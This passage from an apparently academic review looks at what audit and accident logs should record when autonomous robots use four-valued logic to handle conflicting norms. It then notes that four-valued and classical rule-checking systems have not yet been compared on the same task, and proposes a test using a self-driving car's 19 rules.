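An entry that gives Ov the value *both* helps an auditor, but it doesn't show where the two marks came from. The auditor would also need the text and version of each document, its translation into symbols, and the name of whoever approved that translation. Other necessary records are the list of statements with the value *both*, the rules behind each one, and the definition of compliance that the operator uses in its reports.

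A court would probably want to know who had the authority to settle the conflict, who chose the robot's default behaviour, and when. If the log shows that Ov had the value both for six months before a complaint, the operator will find it hard to claim that nobody knew. Operators therefore have a reason to resolve conflicts promptly, but also to prefer software that never records them.

An accident investigator most needs the sequence of events. Calinescu and colleagues give an example of a suitable format, although their record comes from checking a design before deployment. It lists a care robot's events in order, with a marker for each minute. A user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon that task and two more to call for help, which breaks a four-minute limit. The delivery robot's log should include what the microphone and camera reported,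 which rules applied, which actions the controller rejected and what the robot then did. It should also include definitions of its terms, because "recorded video" could mean that the camera was running or that a file survived.

Some agent software already keeps part of this record. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system that runs language-model agents and ranks norms on 14 levels, from ethical duties down to aesthetic preferences. The system records an ordered list of the rules that produced each verdict. Someone investigating a conflict would also need to know which norms were overridden.

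### Missing comparisons

These burdens would be easier to judge if researchers had run a four-valued system and a classical or defeasible one on the same task, but none of the studies discussed here does so for an autonomous system. Feng and colleagues tested only a classical checker, and they could not compare it quantitatively even with two rival tools because the tools define defects differently. Allen and colleagues left their comparison with classical reasoning to future work.

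The proofs show that FDE keeps contradictions from spreading to unrelated conclusions and that some of its questions take little computation to answer, but not that a robot using FDE would make fewer mistakes than one with a good classical checker and a ranked list of rules. Until someone tests this, any claim that four values do or don't improve safety in practice is a guess.

The 19 rules for the self-driving car would be a good first test. Researchers could give these rules to a four-valued system, a defeasible one and a simple engine that acts on the first matching rule, each with the same traffic situations and time limit. They could then count the conflicts each system finds before deployment and the wrong actions it takes afterwards. Lawyers who had not seen the runs could try to work out from each log alone which rule the car broke and who decided that it should break it.
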